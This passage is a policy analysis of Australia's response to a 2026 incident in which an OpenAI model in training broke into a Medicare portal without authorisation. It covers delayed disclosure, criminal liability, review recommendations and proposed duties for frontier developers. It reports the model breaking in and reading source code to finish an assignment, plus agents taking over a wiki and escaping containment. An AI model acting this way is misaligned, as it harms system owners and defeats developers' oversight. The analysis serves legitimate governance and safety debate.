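| Email to the Prime Minister's office learning of it | From 10 September | Nine days |
| Email to public announcement | 10 to 24 September | Two weeks |

OpenAI's 29-day delay in notifying Services Australia is the hardest part to excuse. During that time, OpenAI was already under pressure over a swarm of its agents that had taken over a German wiki. The company confirmed that incident only after a news agency reported it, according to Nolan (2026). On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that such events needed more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the company promised a framework for reporting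 attacks by "escaped AI agents" the same day. By then, OpenAI had known about the Medicare portal incident for at least 24 days, and it waited five more before emailing Services Australia.

The email went to an inbox for cyber security tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability". Staff found it in a daily check the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian AI Safety Institute and the Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Albanese then disclosed the break-in at the United Nations General Assembly in New York, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

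Under a duty to report within 72 hours of discovery, the government would have been told by about 15 August, almost four weeks earlier. But it would still have known nothing for the first eight weeks. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company little reason to look for problems. Better monitoring during training would have saved more time than faster reporting. The government could shorten its own nine days without legislation by giving developers a staffed contact point for AI incidents.

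### What kind of event it was

The incident was not misuse, because nobody asked the model to break into anything. That distinction matters less to the people defending a website, because a criminal could have reached the same files by telling a model with the same skills to break in.

Loss of control is a closer fit, because the model acted against OpenAI's intentions and nobody stopped it. But the term also means that people cannot reliably stop or correct the system, and OpenAI has reported no sign that the model resisted a shutdown or copied itself elsewhere. OpenAI's staff could presumably have ended the run within seconds if they had known about it. Arguably, staff can't reliably stop something they don't notice, and OpenAI took almost two months to notice this. On balance, "failure of supervision" seems the better description, but the argument for "loss of control" would be much stronger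 if the model could do serious damage in an hour.

The government called the model "a rogue AI agent". An expert quoted by Scimex about the Hugging Face incident warned against such language because it suggests that a system has developed its own motive. That warning also applies here, because the model showed no sign of malice. Its behaviour was misaligned in that it pursued a mundane assignment by means its developer had not authorised.

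The incident was also an ordinary security failure. The portal had a flaw that a human intruder could have used, and Services Australia apparently didn't detect the break-in for 12 weeks. In *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*, Jha (2026) asks who is responsible for keeping government systems secure. Defence minister Richard Marles said in November that the rapid review "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place". But Services Australia learned of the intrusion from the developer of the AI that broke in, which is hard to reconcile with his claim. In October, the government also had to take several websites offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

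Fixing the portal would not change the model's behaviour, however. Most researchers who found a way into a government server would not read its source code to answer a question about skin cream. A model that does so may do the same on other servers.

The incident is weak evidence about catastrophic harm. Nothing published suggests that this model could have shut down Medicare's payment systems, let alone a power grid, and the statistics it obtained were aggregates. The incident is better evidence about the safeguards that would have to work in a more dangerous case, because OpenAI ran a model without its usual protections, connected it to the internet and did not notice when it broke into a government system. The German wiki and Hugging Face incidents make it hard to dismiss this as a freak event.

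OpenAI has disclosed only a handful of cases among the billions of runs it searched, which should temper that conclusion. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI may have missed some. But even if a serious break-in happened only once in every billion runs, a company doing several billion runs would have several break-ins, and it could not control whether the next one involved a statistics portal or a hospital.

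### OpenAI's apology and changes

OpenAI published an apology on 28 September for both the unauthorised access and how it responded. Albanese told reporters that the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public, but in November his government called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate".

Jason Kwon of OpenAI repeated the apology to the Joint Select Committee in Sydney on 6 October, and the company conceded that it had botched the handling, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman did not attend. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, thought his absence spared the company some scrutiny.

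OpenAI says it has added network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls to block live internet access. Blocking access would have prevented the Medicare portal incident if the controls had held. But the models that attacked Hugging Face escaped an environment meant to contain them, so monitoring is still needed in case the restrictions fail. This is difficult because a model learning to do online research makes a great many requests to government websites, almost all of them harmless. Software has to identify the harmful ones quickly enough for staff to stop the run. OpenAI has not published figures on how well its new monitoring does this.

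The company also supports mandatory reporting of such incidents. This is welcome, though OpenAI gives up fairly little by doing so now, since its reputation would suffer badly if it concealed another break-in. A legal duty would matter more for its competitors, and for OpenAI itself once public attention has moved on.

### Existing duties to report

Australia already had several laws on reporting cyber incidents in June 2026. None of them fits a company whose own model is the intruder.

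| Rule | Who has to report | Why it did not bind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Data breach scheme in the Privacy Act | The organisation that holds the personal information, if serious harm is likely | Services Australia held the data, and the government believes no personal information was involved |
| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | The organisation responsible for the affected infrastructure | OpenAI did not run the portal |
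| Cyber Security Act 2024 | Businesses that make a ransomware payment | Nobody paid a ransom |
| Protective Security Policy Framework | Federal agencies | OpenAI is not an agency |

These rules mostly place the duty on the victim. That made sense when intruders were criminals or foreign spies, who would not report themselves. A frontier AI company is an unusual intruder because it has a known address, lawyers and detailed records of what its model did. In this case OpenAI was also the only party that knew about the break-in, so a rule that relied on the victim could not work until the company chose to send its email.

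Foreign law would not have helped much either. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report some critical safety incidents to Californian officials rather than Australian ones. Its definition of an incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so it probably would not cover a model reading a foreign government's statistics files. The duty Albanese proposed in November, to notify the Australian government rapidly, would fill this gap if Parliament legislates it and defines an incident broadly enough.

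### Why a prosecution would be difficult

Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports that several Australian experts wanted prosecutors to charge OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report that the company will not face criminal penalties. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether that was because OpenAI had not technically broken the law.

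The basic hacking offence in the federal Criminal Code shows the problem. Prosecutors have to prove that a person caused unauthorised access to restricted data, intended to cause it, and knew it was unauthorised. The first part is plausible here, since OpenAI employees started the run. But the employee who assigned a question about skin medicines did not intend a break-in, and apparently nobody at the company knew about the June break-in until August, which is too late to establish intent at the time.

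The model cannot be the defendant, because the law does not treat software as a person. It is also unclear whether a court could attribute the model's actions to the company. The Code attributes to a company the conduct of its employees, officers and agents, but an "agent" in this sense is a legal person who acts on the company's behalf, so an AI agent probably does not qualify.

Prosecutors can sometimes establish a company's intention by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law in question. They would need evidence that OpenAI accepted break-ins as a normal part of training. Running a model without full safeguards may have been careless, but that alone would not show that the company tolerated crime.

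If a second incident occurred, a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI knowingly ran the risk, because it now knows that its models sometimes do this. That argument would probably still fail under the basic offence, which requires knowing that a particular entry is unauthorised, not just that some run may go wrong. The law would need to change for recklessness or negligence to be enough. In late November, lawyers were still debating who should answer for increasingly autonomous systems, and Taylor (2026) took up the question in *Humans or robots?*.

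### What the rapid review recommended

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the review with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, ASD, the Institute and Services Australia, so some of these bodies were examining their own performance. The government published the 18 recommendations but not the findings behind them, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Outsiders cannot check Marles' praise of the agencies or find out whether the review examined why the email took nine days to reach senior officials.

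The main recommendations vary in how much they commit the government to:

| Subject | What the review proposed | Type of request |
|---|---|---|
| Government systems | Train agency staff in AI, strengthen baseline cyber defences and make fewer systems reachable from the internet | Act |
| Frontier AI companies in Australia | Encourage them to set up research, training and safety work in the country | Act, though only by encouragement |
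| National crisis plans | Examine how AI could affect the hazards in each plan, and report findings and changes by the end of 2026 | Consider, with a deadline |
| Incident reporting | Mandatory, time-bound reports on matters including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents by AI agents | Consider |
| Protection for people who report | Legal protection for disclosures by developers and others, including about near misses | Explore |
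| Criminal law | Penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", a "failure to prevent" offence, or both | Consider |
| The Institute | Work out what capacity it needs for technical research and evaluation | Consider |

The review's firmest recommendations were about the government's own computers and staff. It recommended only further consideration of measures that could bind AI companies. A government can accept a recommendation to consider a measure, then reject the measure without breaking its promise. The review therefore created no new duty for OpenAI or anyone else. The headline of Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) matches the separate legislative plan that Albanese announced the same day, which went further than the review.

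The crisis plan recommendation is less eye-catching but useful. The National AI Plan had already promised to consider how AI incidents fit into crisis management, but set no date. Agencies now have one, and those responsible for a power failure plan, for example, have to consider what an AI agent could do to the grid.

### The "failure to prevent" offence

The review's most ambitious idea is the possible new offence, which would cover a company "responsible for developing" a model if the model engaged in "harmful conduct" that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Prosecutors could focus on the company's precautions and would not need to find a person who intended the break-in. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* described the offence as a world first.

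The approach has a precedent in Australian law. Since 2024, a company can be guilty of failing to prevent foreign bribery when someone associated with it pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures. An AI offence would also need to specify who bears the burden of proof. Prosecutors who had to prove that OpenAI's precautions were unreasonable would depend heavily on records held in California, whereas requiring OpenAI to prove that they were reasonable would give it a strong incentive to keep good records.

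It is uncertain whether the offence would have covered the events of June. OpenAI added network restrictions and monitoring soon afterwards, which suggests that it could have done so earlier. But a court would have to avoid judging by hindsight, and there is little agreed practice for supervising a model in training. The company could also argue that reading aggregate statistics was not "harmful conduct", and quote Albanese's remark that the implications were minor. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the incident would have breached his proposed laws.

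Parliament would also need to decide what "responsible for developing" means for models that anyone can download, since users can remove safeguards that were reasonable at release.

Toby Walsh, the AI professor who had clashed with senators over OpenAI's testimony, thought that AI company executives should be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt. Executives would take personal liability seriously, but it could also make them more cautious about what they put in writing, which would be a problem for a reporting system that depends on frank accounts of what went wrong.

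The review's proposals conflict in a similar way. A company that reports a break-in within days could be giving prosecutors the evidence for a "failure to prevent" case. To protect disclosures, the review suggested following the existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how the government can use information that organisations share about cyber incidents, so that they can ask for help without incriminating themselves. Extending those rules to AI developers would encourage early reports, especially of near misses that nobody else would discover. If the protection were too broad, though, a careless company could escape punishment by reporting promptly. A reasonable compromise would be to protect the contents of a report but let prosecutors use evidence obtained independently, and to make concealment a separate offence.

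## Parliament's 2026 inquiry and the training of frontier models in Australia

In late 2026, Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence considered whether American companies should train frontier models in Australia, and what the government should ask for in return. Training builds a model's abilities by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and the largest models need very big data centres. The committee supported the idea, with conditions. The Albanese government was already seeking this kind of investment, partly because it hoped this would make Australia safer. Hosting would probably give Australia some influence over developers' safety practices, but only over companies that come, and only for demands they would rather meet than leave.

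### An inquiry with a 25-day deadline

Both houses set up the committee on 20 August 2026, after the government agreed to an Opposition proposal. Labor MP Jo Briskey and Liberal senator Jonathon Duniam co-chaired it. In *Joint Statement*, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) put national security first among the subjects they wanted the committee to explore. The law firm Clayton Utz counted 13 areas of focus, including the adequacy of existing laws, data sovereignty and copyright. It also noted that a single economy-wide framework for regulating AI had already been ruled out, so the committee was unlikely to revive the AI Act that senators had wanted in 2024.

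Public submissions closed on 14 September, and the final report was due on 30 November. The inquiry had just over three months, while the 2024 Senate committee took about eight.

The government disclosed the Medicare portal incident on 24 September, ten days after submissions closed, so anyone who met the deadline wrote without knowing about the most relevant Australian case. The committee could still consider the incident in its hearings, where OpenAI apologised on 6 October, but it sent its early advice to Albanese only six days later.

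### The October letter

The letter ran to more than six pages, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). Briskey told reporters that members disagreed about the overall approach but had reached consensus on the letter. Two of the recommendations that Xinhua reported were aimed at frontier developers:

- The government should place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents.
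- Security agencies should get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia.

The committee also wanted an immediate review of the protections on government data, and a continuing parliamentary inquiry that could quickly review new regulation.

The proposal for independent experts has a rough precedent in the United States, where the nuclear regulator posts resident inspectors at power plants. Those inspectors work for the regulator, have a legal right of entry and check the plant against detailed rules. An expert inside an AI company would have far fewer agreed rules to apply. The expert's independence would depend on who paid them and whether the company could restrict what they saw.

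An expert with access to OpenAI's security records could have told the Australian government about the Medicare portal incident in mid-August, about four weeks before the company did. The expert would probably not have noticed the break-in during June or July, when OpenAI's own staff didn't know about it. One person cannot watch a company's billions of runs and would have to rely mostly on its monitoring software. The proposal would therefore do more to prevent concealment than to detect misbehaviour.

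It is also unclear how Australia could make a company in San Francisco accept an Australian expert. The government could make this another condition of training or selling in Australia. The US government might object to either, since it has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American authorities have examined them.

Early access would be easier to arrange and would clearly help defenders. Australia's cyber defenders got access to Claude Mythos in June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced it. With access before the announcement, ASD could have tested the model against Australian systems and based its first advice on the results. But the Institute is not a security agency, so the government would need to include it separately. Unlike the Institute, ASD conducts offensive cyber operations, so it has an interest in using a model's hacking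 abilities as well as in limiting them.

The condition would need careful drafting. A company could do 90% of a model's training in Australia, finish it in Texas, and then argue that it had not trained the finished model in Australia. "Early" could mean a week before release or several months earlier, while training is still under way. Only the second would help with a model like OpenAI's prototype, which caused damage before anyone planned to release it. Neither recommendation, as Xinhua reported them, would let officials pause a training run or delay a release. Officials would know more about a dangerous model but would still have to persuade the company to act.

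### The complaint about vetting

Senator David Pocock, an independent on the committee, complained that the Prime Minister's office had checked the letter before the committee sent it. AAP saw a marked-up copy, on which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages. Pocock said he was increasingly concerned that the committee's work was serving "a political purpose" rather than providing real scrutiny. The Queenslander reported that Briskey and Duniam insisted the committee was still working independently.

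The marked-up copy is good evidence that the adviser reviewed the recommendations, but much weaker evidence that the adviser changed them. The published account includes no example of a passage that the committee softened or removed. The frontier recommendations were also fairly demanding, which makes heavy interference less likely.

The complaint still matters, because a committee that examines the government's AI policy should not need the Prime Minister's office to approve its advice. A recommendation also puts less outside pressure on the government if the government has already indicated that it can accept it. The government was working on the same subject at the time, and its own consultation on AI training had closed on 9 October, three days before the letter.

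### The final report and Pocock's dissent

The committee delivered its final report by 24 November, with more than 40 recommendations on subjects including data centres and small business. It supported developing the capability to train frontier models in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. It also recommended placing conditions on the companies that train the models and reserving computing capacity for domestic use.

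Reserved capacity could help with safety if some of it went to the Institute, whose budget leaves little for computing. Researchers could use it to run demanding tests on open-weight models. They would still need separate permission to test a company's unreleased models.

The committee turned the idea of a continuing inquiry into a recommendation for a dedicated parliamentary committee on AI. This is modest but sensible, since models change much faster than Parliament usually reviews laws. Dynamic Business reported that the committee also proposed an AI safety regulator, while acknowledging that Albanese had already flagged one on 10 November. The final report came too late to influence that announcement, though it could still influence the legislation. The October letter was better timed, but the rapid review was advising the government in the same weeks, so the letter's influence is hard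 to judge.

Pocock wrote a 69-page dissenting report. CPA's *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, quotes him saying that Labor and the Coalition seemed "hellbent" on helping American companies build data centres and train frontier models. He said the committee's recommendations did not address, or were too weak on, some issues of fundamental concern to the community. He also accused the major parties of not taking AI's risks seriously and of relying on "unrealistic promises of 'leverage'".

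### Why the government wants frontier training in Australia

The Prime Minister's department (PM&C) set out the government's position in *Getting it right*, a consultation paper published in September 2026. Officials wrote that Australia must not forgo investment in data centres, which they considered essential to national security, productivity and resilience. They said that Australia, as a trusted member of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, could provide infrastructure for its region. One heading states that Australia's security and safety "will benefit from AI training".

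The department included partnerships with leading AI firms in its definition of "sovereign AI capability". This is a loose use of "sovereign", because a partner can leave, and the White House showed in September that it could influence what American partners share. Britain, like Australia, is a Five Eyes member, but its membership did not protect its testers from this influence.

Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026) reported that the government's cyber chief was pushing Anthropic and OpenAI to train models in Australia. The rapid review also recommended encouraging frontier companies to come to the country. Duniam warned that the government had limited time to act if Australia wanted to pursue AI on its own terms rather than those dictated by big technology companies or foreign powers.

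Early access is the most convincing of the argument's three parts, because even a few weeks' warning helps defenders and a company can grant that access at little expense.

The security argument is more mixed. Domestic computing capacity would be useful if a conflict cut Australia off from overseas data centres. But a data centre that trains a frontier model also holds the model's weights, which foreign spies and criminals would want to steal, and Australia would have to help protect those weights. Keeping training overseas gives Australia little protection from a model that misbehaves during training, since OpenAI's prototype reached the Medicare portal over the internet.

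The argument about influence depends on the terms. In the September consultation, the government proposed binding safety and security baselines for organisations that carry out large-scale training in Australia, and a duty to report certain AI incidents, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). Albanese said the government did not aim to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia could then lose the investment altogether. His description of the trade-off is fair, but it also shows companies that the government is worried about losing them.

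### How much leverage a host government has

A government that hosts training can impose conditions that cost a developer up to roughly what it gains by training there instead of in its next-best location. Suppose that training in Australia saves a developer A$200 million a year because land and renewable power are easier to get. The developer would probably accept a duty to report incidents, which might cost a few million dollars. It would also accept early access for security agencies if their tests could run alongside its own. But if a condition delayed the model's worldwide release by three months, and the model would earn A$500 million a month, the delay could cost up to A$1.5 billion and the developer would train somewhere else.

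The government gains bargaining power once the company has built its data centre. The company can't move the buildings or the grid connection, and it may have signed long contracts for power. Leaving would be expensive, so the government could demand more. Economists who study foreign-owned mines call this shift the "obsolescing bargain".

A data centre gives the host less of this advantage than a mine does. Ore stays in the ground, but a company can copy a trained model to another country in hours or days. The company will also need to replace its chips every few years, and it can put the new ones elsewhere. Companies know that governments may demand more later, so they are likely to ask for guarantees before they invest that the rules will stay the same. Such a guarantee would be particularly unwise for frontier AI, because nobody knows what a model trained in 2029 will be able to do.

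The government would also come to depend on the company. If a data centre pays for a new wind farm, employs local people and supplies computing power to Australian researchers, ministers will be reluctant to suspend its training licence over a disputed safety test. Hosting would add to the pressure on the Institute, whose department is trying to attract AI investment.

This is the strongest reason to settle the safety conditions before approving the projects. Pocock proposed pausing all data centre approvals until stringent rules are in place, with transitional arrangements for centres already operating or under construction. His rules, as CPA described them, were mainly about energy, water and communities, but setting the rules before granting approvals makes sense for safety too. A full pause is probably broader than necessary, because most data centres do not train frontier models. The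 government could get much of the benefit by withholding approval only for frontier training until its legislation passes, which it expects to happen in early 2027.

Copyright gives the government something else to bargain with. Clayton Utz described copyright reform as a "critical dependency" for AI training and the data centre investment that would come with it. If ministers made it easier to train models legally in Australia, they could limit the change to developers that accept the safety conditions. If they changed copyright law first and negotiated about safety afterwards, they would already have given away one of the things the companies most want. Pocock opposes any change to copyright law, so he would not offer developers this concession.

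Hosting is not the only way to impose conditions. Parliament can also set terms for companies that sell in Australia, and the two methods reach different models:

| Model | Condition on training in Australia | Condition on selling in Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and sold in Australia | Applies | Applies |
| Trained abroad and sold in Australia | Does not apply | Applies |
| Prototype trained in Australia and not yet sold | Applies | Applies only if the law covers the company's wider conduct |
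| Prototype trained abroad and not yet sold | Does not apply | Applies only if the law covers the company's wider conduct |
| Open-weight model from a company with no business in Australia | Does not apply | Does not apply in practice |

OpenAI's prototype was presumably in the fourth group, so a condition on training in Australia would have done nothing about the Medicare portal incident. Most of the frontier models that Australians use are in the second group. Regulation should therefore rely mainly on conditions on sale, and the government can require incident reports from developers that don't train models in Australia.

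Hosting training in Australia puts people, equipment and perhaps records within reach of an Australian court. A judge could order the operator of a data centre in Sydney to preserve its logs, which is much harder when the records are in California. Inspectors could also visit the data centre. But the researchers who understand the model might still work in San Francisco, and a technician who replaces faulty chips in Sydney may know nothing about what the model is learning. Conditions on training would be more valuable if they required the company to keep some safety staff and detailed training records in Australia.

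### Critics of the inquiry

Darcie Newland of the Working with Women Alliance asked whether the inquiry was scrutiny or a "corporate sales pitch". In The Point's *AI Select Committee*, she wrote that parliamentarians had let AI companies advertise freely at a hearing. She was more concerned that talk of systems escaping human control was drawing attention away from harm that AI already does, such as sexualised fake images, synthetic child abuse material and discrimination in hiring. She said the committee did not ask about these harms.

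Newland's complaint about priorities resembles the one digital rights groups made in 2024, and the same reply applies: the government can deal with both. The Medicare portal incident also makes it harder to treat misbehaving models as purely a future problem. But her observation about tone applies to frontier risk too. She contrasted the government's distrust of technology companies in its digital duty of care plans with its welcome for AI developers as economic partners. Politicians who mainly ask a company what would persuade it to invest have less time to ask how it supervises its training runs.

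She also rejected what she called an "artificial choice" between accepting AI on the industry's terms and being left behind. Local technology companies and AI experts offered senators another option in October. They wanted the government to build domestic capability from the ground up rather than rely solely on American companies training models in Australia, and to bypass free trade agreements if necessary to buy from local firms, Hendry reported. Those firms would profit from the policy, and an Australian model would not make foreign models any safer. But building one could give agencies an alternative if an American company withdrew its products, and train engineers whom the Institute might later hire.

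## The six duties proposed for frontier AI companies

The six duties Albanese announced on 10 November 2026 would be Australia's first binding safety rules for developers of frontier models. He also announced a regulator to enforce them. The duties include outside testing and incident reporting, which the government had previously left voluntary. He did not announce a power to stop a dangerous model, and the government has yet to define most of the terms that will determine how much the duties achieve.

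### The July plan for AI standards

The return to binding rules began on 15 July, when Albanese promised legislated Australian Standards for AI, mainly covering data centres and copyright. He and his colleagues wanted to set rules on power supply and water, and to make large data centres pay their full share of grid connection costs and cut their power use when the grid needs it. They also said no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control.

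The new Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department would coordinate the design of the standards. Greens senator David Shoebridge objected that the office would have no statutory powers and called it "a single door in his office", SBS reported. He was right about the powers, although an office that only prepares legislation doesn't need them.

The plan left room to address catastrophic risk. The standards were to build on government work in areas including defence and national security, according to Computer Weekly. Five days before the speech, Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, divided AI safety into everyday harms and frontier risks and indicated that new regulatory powers were under consideration, according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026). But the July announcement did not require developers to test models or report incidents.

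The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, which followed on 20 July, did not either. Its five priorities mostly dealt with everyday harms, such as unfair automated decisions by federal agencies. The digital duty of care comes closest to frontier risk, but it is meant to protect people who use a service, and a prototype in training has no users. Ministers said the list was not exhaustive and pointed to the Institute's testing of frontier systems, which was voluntary for developers.

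Neither July announcement therefore dealt with catastrophic risk. The Medicare portal incident had already happened, but OpenAI did not tell the government about it until September. The law firm White & Case nonetheless told businesses in its *Australian AI Update* that "enforceable, AI-specific obligations are on the horizon".

### Who would be covered, and when

The government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The duties would apply to those that want to operate in Australia. This is a much narrower group than the 2024 guardrails would have covered. It would exclude, for example, a ten-person firm that adapts a free model for its own staff.

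But the definition has no threshold. "Most advanced" could mean three companies or fifteen, depending on whether it includes developers whose models are six months behind the leaders. "Operating in Australia" could mean having an office in Sydney, having paying customers, or running a website that Australians can open. A company that doesn't know whether it is covered can't prepare, and one that wants to avoid the duties will argue that they don't apply to it.

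Albanese said the regulator would be part of bills the government was still writing, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026). Some early coverage made the plan sound more advanced than it is. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reported that the government had established the regulator.

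Reports also differ on when the legislation will be introduced. EconoTimes reported that the government had not given a date and that more consultation would come first. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expected it in early 2027. The reports probably differ because the duties will go into the Australian AI Standards legislation, as Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* describes. In July, ministers expected to legislate those standards early in 2027, but that target is for the whole package, not specifically for the safety duties. Information Age took it to mean when a bill would reach Parliament. If so, the duties might not take effect until much later.

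Putting the duties in this package could delay them. The same legislation is supposed to settle who pays for data centres' electricity and how artists control the use of their work, and both have well-organised opponents. A dispute over copyright, for example, could hold up incident reporting, which hardly anyone opposes. The government could avoid this by putting the safety duties in a separate bill.

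### What each duty would require

Companies would have to maintain **security controls** at every stage of development and deployment. They would presumably have to protect a model's weights from theft, limit which staff can use it, and monitor what it does during training. Security usually means keeping intruders out, but in June OpenAI failed to contain a model, so the bill should cover both. It should also specify whether "deployment" includes a company's internal use of a model. Lawyers can read "deploy" that broadly in most American and European AI laws and bills, but a developer would have good reason to argue that it excludes internal use.

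**Management of serious risks.** A company would have to identify the serious risks of its models and reduce them. The government has not said which risks are serious or how far a company must reduce them. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, notes continuing disagreement among experts about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to deal with them. If a developer found that its model could guide a novice through making a virus, it could train the model to refuse, sell it only to vetted laboratories, or shelve it, and could describe any of these as managing the risk. Ministers could start with the Seoul statement's descriptions of misuse and loss of control, which would give companies and the regulator more guidance than the word "serious".

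**Independent evaluation.** Companies would have to allow outsiders to evaluate their models. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called independent assessment crucial to AI security, White reported. A duty to allow evaluation does not by itself require a model to pass. The government has not said who chooses and pays the evaluators, whether they see a model before its release, whether they can test it without its safeguards, or what follows a bad result. Testing only the public chatbot for a week would count as an evaluation, but it would reveal little that an ordinary customer could not find out.

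An American proposal shows how such a duty can fail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for compulsory government evaluation before release. The evaluator could not block a model, and developers could release it anyway if the evaluator missed a deadline. The rule would therefore depend on the evaluator having the capacity to finish on time. If Australia set a similar deadline, the Australian AI Safety Institute's small team could easily miss it.

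**Rapid incident reporting.** Home affairs minister Tony Burke said companies should report "immediately" when AI "goes rogue", but the government has not set a time limit in hours or said when it would begin. It is also unclear what counts as an incident, since Mills refers to significant incidents and So to cyber security incidents. If only cyber incidents count, a company would not have to report that its chatbot had helped a customer design a pathogen. If only significant incidents count, the company will at first have to judge which ones are significant. Such definitions can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the United States passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents in 2022 and still had no settled definition four years later.

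The duty should also cover incidents abroad. The July break-in at Hugging Face had no known Australian victim, but it was a warning that OpenAI could not reliably contain its models.

**Published frameworks.** Each company would publish and maintain a safety and security framework covering governance, risk management and transparency. This is probably the easiest duty to meet, since several leading developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily. It would be most useful if the regulator could penalise a company for breaking its own framework. But that would also encourage companies to write vague ones, because a breach of a promise to "take appropriate measures" is hard to prove. The bill could reduce this problem by requiring specifics, such as the model abilities that would make the company stop a training run.

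**Keeping up with standards.** Companies would have to adapt as standards change with the technology, much as Good Ancestors proposed in 2025. The government has not said who would write the standards. If a minister or the regulator set them through regulations, either house of Parliament could normally reject them. If the companies wrote most of them, they would largely be regulating themselves. This duty gets the least attention, but it may be the most important one by 2030 because any technical test in the original Act will be out of date by then.

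### The regulator and its penalties

The regulator would check compliance and work with the Institute on technical oversight, according to White. Marles also expected closer cooperation with ASD and the National Office of Cyber Security. This is a change from July, when Charlton argued that existing regulators could act faster than a new one.

The legislation could specify which information the Institute's staff may pass to the regulator, so that developers keep speaking frankly to the Institute. The government has not said whether the regulator will be an independent agency, how many people it will employ, or whether it can inspect premises and demand documents.

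Albanese has promised "significant penalties" but has not said how large they would be. One possible model is Australian privacy law, which has penalties of up to A$50 million for serious and repeated breaches. That maximum is less than OpenAI spent on research and development in an average day of 2025. A large developer would find it harder to treat a penalty based on a percentage of worldwide revenue as a business expense. The rapid review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which is separate from the duties and which the government has promised only to consider.

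In the opinion column *Australian government set to hold big AI responsible*, Stark (2026) welcomed the plan but noted that the government had said little about how it would carry it out. Stark also asked whether the plan was too weak when AI companies were struggling to control their own models. The question is fair, and the answer depends on what the bill contains.

### The British committee's ten gaps

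On the day Albanese spoke, a committee of British MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, approved for printing a report that identified ten gaps in the United Kingdom's arrangements for AI safety. Those gaps are a useful checklist for his plan. Britain has no frontier AI law either, so using them means comparing Australia's proposal with what the MPs thought a country needs.

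| Gap identified by the committee | Australian plan | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | "Serious" risk has no definition | Left open |
| Legal power to get access to models | Companies must allow evaluation; access before release is unclear | Partly covered |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Companies must allow independent evaluation | Covered in outline |
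| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Security controls apply during development; internal use is unclear | Partly covered |
| Safety evidence before release | Companies must manage risks, but the government has not said they must prove anything before release | Left open |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Companies must notify the government rapidly | Covered in outline |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | The government has announced only penalties | Omitted |
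| Safeguards for irreversible release | No separate rule for open-weight models | Omitted |
| Liability and redress | A criminal offence is under consideration; nothing new for victims | Left open |
| Protection for whistleblowers | The government accepted a recommendation to explore it | Left open |

The most serious omission is a power to order a company to suspend a model. Suppose the regulator learns that criminals have started using a chatbot on sale to shut down hospital computers. It could seek a penalty, which might take a year, but it could not order the company to suspend the model. Most companies would probably cooperate, but the power is needed for a company that disputes the evidence. The MPs noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a government and a company assess a model's safety differently.

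A stop order would also have drawbacks. Thousands of businesses might depend on the model, and the regulator could be wrong. Parliament could limit the power to temporary orders that a court reviews within days.

The government has not adopted the higher standard that Good Ancestors proposed for open-weight models in 2025, though the duty to manage serious risks might make a developer think harder before publishing a model's weights.

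Whistleblowers matter because the regulator will otherwise know mostly what companies choose to report. An OpenAI employee who disagreed with the company's delay in reporting the Medicare portal incident would have needed to know that Australian law protected them. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends protecting anyone who reasonably believes that what they report is true, not limiting protection to a fixed list of risks, and covering people at outside evaluation organisations. Covering outside evaluators would suit Australia well, since its plan relies on them.

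### Binding rules in the European Union and California

Companies would not be starting from nothing, because most leading developers already have to comply with European and Californian law.

| | European Union | California | Australia (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | General-purpose models; stricter duties usually from 10²⁵ training calculations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; stricter duties for developers with annual revenue above US$500 million | "Most technologically advanced" models |
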